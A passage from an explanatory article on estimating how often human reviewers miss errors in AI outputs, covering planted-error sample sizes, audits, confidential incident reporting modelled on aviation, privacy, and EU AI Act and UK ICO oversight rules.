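If each reviewer gets 20 errors and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. At an average miss rate of 15%, this correlation implies that individual miss rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which seems plausible for a mixed team. One cell then needs about 1,580 errors, shared among 79 reviewers. Six cells need about 9,480 errors and 948,000 reviews. If the same 79 people worked in all six conditions, each would review 12,000 outputs.

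Giving each reviewer more errors to find soon adds little precision. If the correlation among one reviewer's verdicts is 0.1, those verdicts can never provide more information than ten independent ones would. A study with ten reviewers therefore can't get its margin of error below about 7 percentage points, however many errors each reviewer is given.

The correction is necessary only if the reviewers tested represent a larger group. A company that tests its whole team and wants only that team's average needs just the original 545 errors per cell, if each reviewer gets an equal share. The result no longer applies exactly once people leave or join the team.

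Reusing planted errors causes the same problem. If the company shows each of 50 errors to 11 reviewers, it gets 550 verdicts. With a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same error, the multiplier is 2, so the 550 verdicts give the same precision as 275 independent ones.

### Cheaper designs

Few companies can afford 948,000 reviews, and most don't need them. The company in the example only needs to know whether its miss rate is above or below 20%. If the rate is near 15%, a margin of 5 points is just enough, and that takes 196 errors instead of 545.

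The study would also need fewer errors if less precision were acceptable in each cell. With 182 errors in each of the six cells, or 1,092 in all, the rate for each interface is estimated from 546 errors and is still accurate to within 3 points. The rate for each level of fatigue is estimated from 364 errors, with a margin of 3.7 points. The margin for a single cell is about 5 points, which makes it harder to tell whether fatigue does more harm with one interface than with the other.

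Planting errors in 5% of outputs instead of 1% would cut the 327,000 reviews to 65,400. Reviewers probably catch more errors when errors are common, so the company has to correct for the higher planting rate. To estimate the correction, it could plant another 200 errors at 1% in one of the six cells, which adds 20,000 reviews. Suppose reviewers in that cell miss 12% of the errors planted at 5% and 18% of those planted at 1%. The odds of a miss are then about 1.6 times as high at the lower planting rate, and the company can multiply the odds in the other five cells by this factor.

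But with only 200 errors, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5, so a miss rate of 12% at the higher planting rate could correspond to a miss rate of 12% to 25% at the lower one. This design is good for comparing interfaces or shifts, but it is a poor way to find out whether the miss rate is below 20%.

A company can also collect more data on the errors that would do the most damage. With 545 severe errors and 49 minor ones, it would know the miss rate for severe errors to within 3 percentage points and the rate for minor errors to within 10. Audits should favour risky approvals for the same reason. If 400 of 10,000 approved commands touch production data, a random audit of 400 approvals would include only about 16 that do.

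### The order of work

A pilot should come first, because a coding form rarely fits the first cases it is tried on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, wrote a protocol with 38 fields for recording how AI agents' tasks go wrong. A trial on 20 records revealed 14 points where the permitted codes didn't fit. The researchers then added a field for failures of the software around the agent. Such failures accounted for 26 of the 58 failed runs in one set, in which a content filter stopped the agent and the software issued a final answer that no agent had written. The study coded agents' errors rather than reviewers', and an AI model did the coding, but a form for reviewers' errors will probably need similar changes.

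About 50 planted errors are enough for a pilot. The pilot gives a rough miss rate for the sample-size formula and a first hint of how much reviewers differ. It also tests whether the company can withdraw a planted error before it does harm.

Next, the company runs the full seeded test and audits a random sample of approvals and rejections from the same weeks. The audit shows whether the planted errors resemble real ones. If reviewers miss 15% of planted errors, but the audit's estimate of their miss rate for real errors is 35% to 68%, the planted errors were probably too easy. The company should then use the audit's range until it has planted harder errors.

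After each change of model or interface, the company should repeat the test on a smaller scale, with new errors and the same reviewers. Before it sees the results, it should write down which results would show that the earlier rate no longer holds. Suppose reviewers missed 82 of 545 errors (15%) in the first test, and the company plants 200 new errors after an update. If the miss rate had stayed the same, reviewers would rarely miss 43 or more (21.5%), or 18 or fewer (9%).

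A test of this size would detect a rise to 25% about nine times in ten, but a rise to 20% only about one time in three. A result between the two limits is so weak as evidence that nothing has changed that a company close to its break-even point needs a larger repeat test. The earlier rate also stops applying if an audit finds that the new model makes kinds of error that nobody planted, and a sharp change in the false-alarm rate is another reason to discard it.

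### Reviewers who fear punishment

Reviewers who expect to lose their jobs over a miss will hide it if they can. US aviation faced this problem in the 1970s, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered to waive discipline for people who promptly reported incidents. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that people in aviation were still wary of giving this information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, an independent research organisation, to run the programme.

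The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can use it to report incidents they were involved in or saw. According to the FAA, NASA is not allowed to tell the agency who was involved, and people who report within ten days get limited immunity. AVweb's *NASA Forms* explains that the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but imposes no fine or suspension if the act was inadvertent and not criminal.

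An employer could copy much of this. An outside group, such as a university team, would hold the list linking reviewer codes to names, and managers would see only group results. Reviewers could also report near misses, such as approving a deletion and cancelling it just in time, without risking discipline. Approval logs alone seldom reveal why a person erred, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that the great strength of such reports is that they can.

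Aviation reporting programs usually do not protect people who report their own intentional unsafe acts. Copying that exclusion in AI review would be a mistake, because it would keep people who approve prompts without reading them from saying so. An employer that tolerates this habit should protect those who admit to it.

Near-miss reports can't provide an error rate, because they have no denominator. The FAA warns that people differ in whether they know about the reporting system, how motivated they are to report and how serious they think an incident was. It advises against using the reports to determine trends. If near-miss reports double after a company changes its approval screen, reviewers may be making twice as many errors or may be twice as likely to report them.

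NAOMS, a survey of pilots, tried to supply the denominator by asking pilots how many hours they had flown, along with how many events they had experienced. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that many of the answers were implausibly large and that pilots had often rounded their figures, and it suggested asking them to check their logbooks. The committee also criticised the questionnaires for combining very different parts of the industry in a way that nobody could later undo. AI review has an advantage because software can count every prompt and record its conditions. Only the number of dangerous prompts still has to be established with planted errors or an audit.

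### Privacy, secrecy and targets

The fields that make an error rate useful can also identify reviewers. If only one person worked the night shift with the old interface, replacing their name with a random code won't hide who they were. The company can avoid publishing results for groups of fewer than, say, five reviewers, and can destroy the list of names once the study ends. It also has to protect any customer or patient data in the outputs. But removing too much information can make useful comparisons impossible. Until 1995 the aviation database left out even the make and model of the aircraft, so nobody could use it to compare cockpit designs. Removing the interface version from review records would likewise prevent anyone from comparing interfaces.

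Companies have little reason to publish a high miss rate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected similar reluctance from nuclear plants when it sought their simulator results for its SACADA database. Chang and Franklin explain that the developers soon realised a plant's training department would put effort into the system only if it made training easier. They built software that helps instructors write scenarios and review a crew's performance, and researchers get their data from that everyday use. A database of AI review could offer teams something similar, such as a regular list of the errors they miss most. An independent body could then publish pooled rates, with the number of errors and opportunities behind each one, without naming the companies.

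Companies may also worry that a published miss rate will be used against them in court. The European Commission has addressed a related worry about the serious-incident reports it requires from developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

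Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A target for the miss rate can also distort the work, since reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at the job, so bonuses should not depend on miss rates. To detect this problem, the company can keep a third of its planted errors out of all training and feedback. If reviewers miss 10% of the familiar kinds and 25% of those held back, the 25% is the better estimate of how often they will miss errors they haven't seen before.

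### What the law requires

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The duties on human oversight and logging now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

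Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers miss an error.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. But a second person who tends to make the same mistakes as the first would catch few additional errors, and the article sets no limit on the share of false matches that the pair may miss.

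Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, the law specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. These logs identify the reviewers but don't record whether the match was correct. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. A company that deletes them then can't audit older approvals, so it may want to keep a sample for longer if privacy law allows.

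Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they cause. The reports will therefore omit misses that cause no harm, and they won't include the number of reviews. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, more than a year before the others. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which is probably why this duty starts earlier. But those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how many reports providers will file before December 2027.

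The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closer to asking for a measured rate. Its *Human review* guidance says organisations should log each override with its reason and give reviewers a manageable caseload. When people test an AI system, organisations should also document the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error. These targets apply to the AI's errors, not the reviewers'. The guidance mentions testing the reviewers only as an option, through "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

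None of these provisions requires a measured reviewer error rate. Technical standards may still do so, since the July law requires the Commission to request standards for the high-risk duties without undue delay. The EU's training rule for airport screeners with low scores offers a precedent, though a similar rule for people who review AI outputs would also have to limit false alarms.
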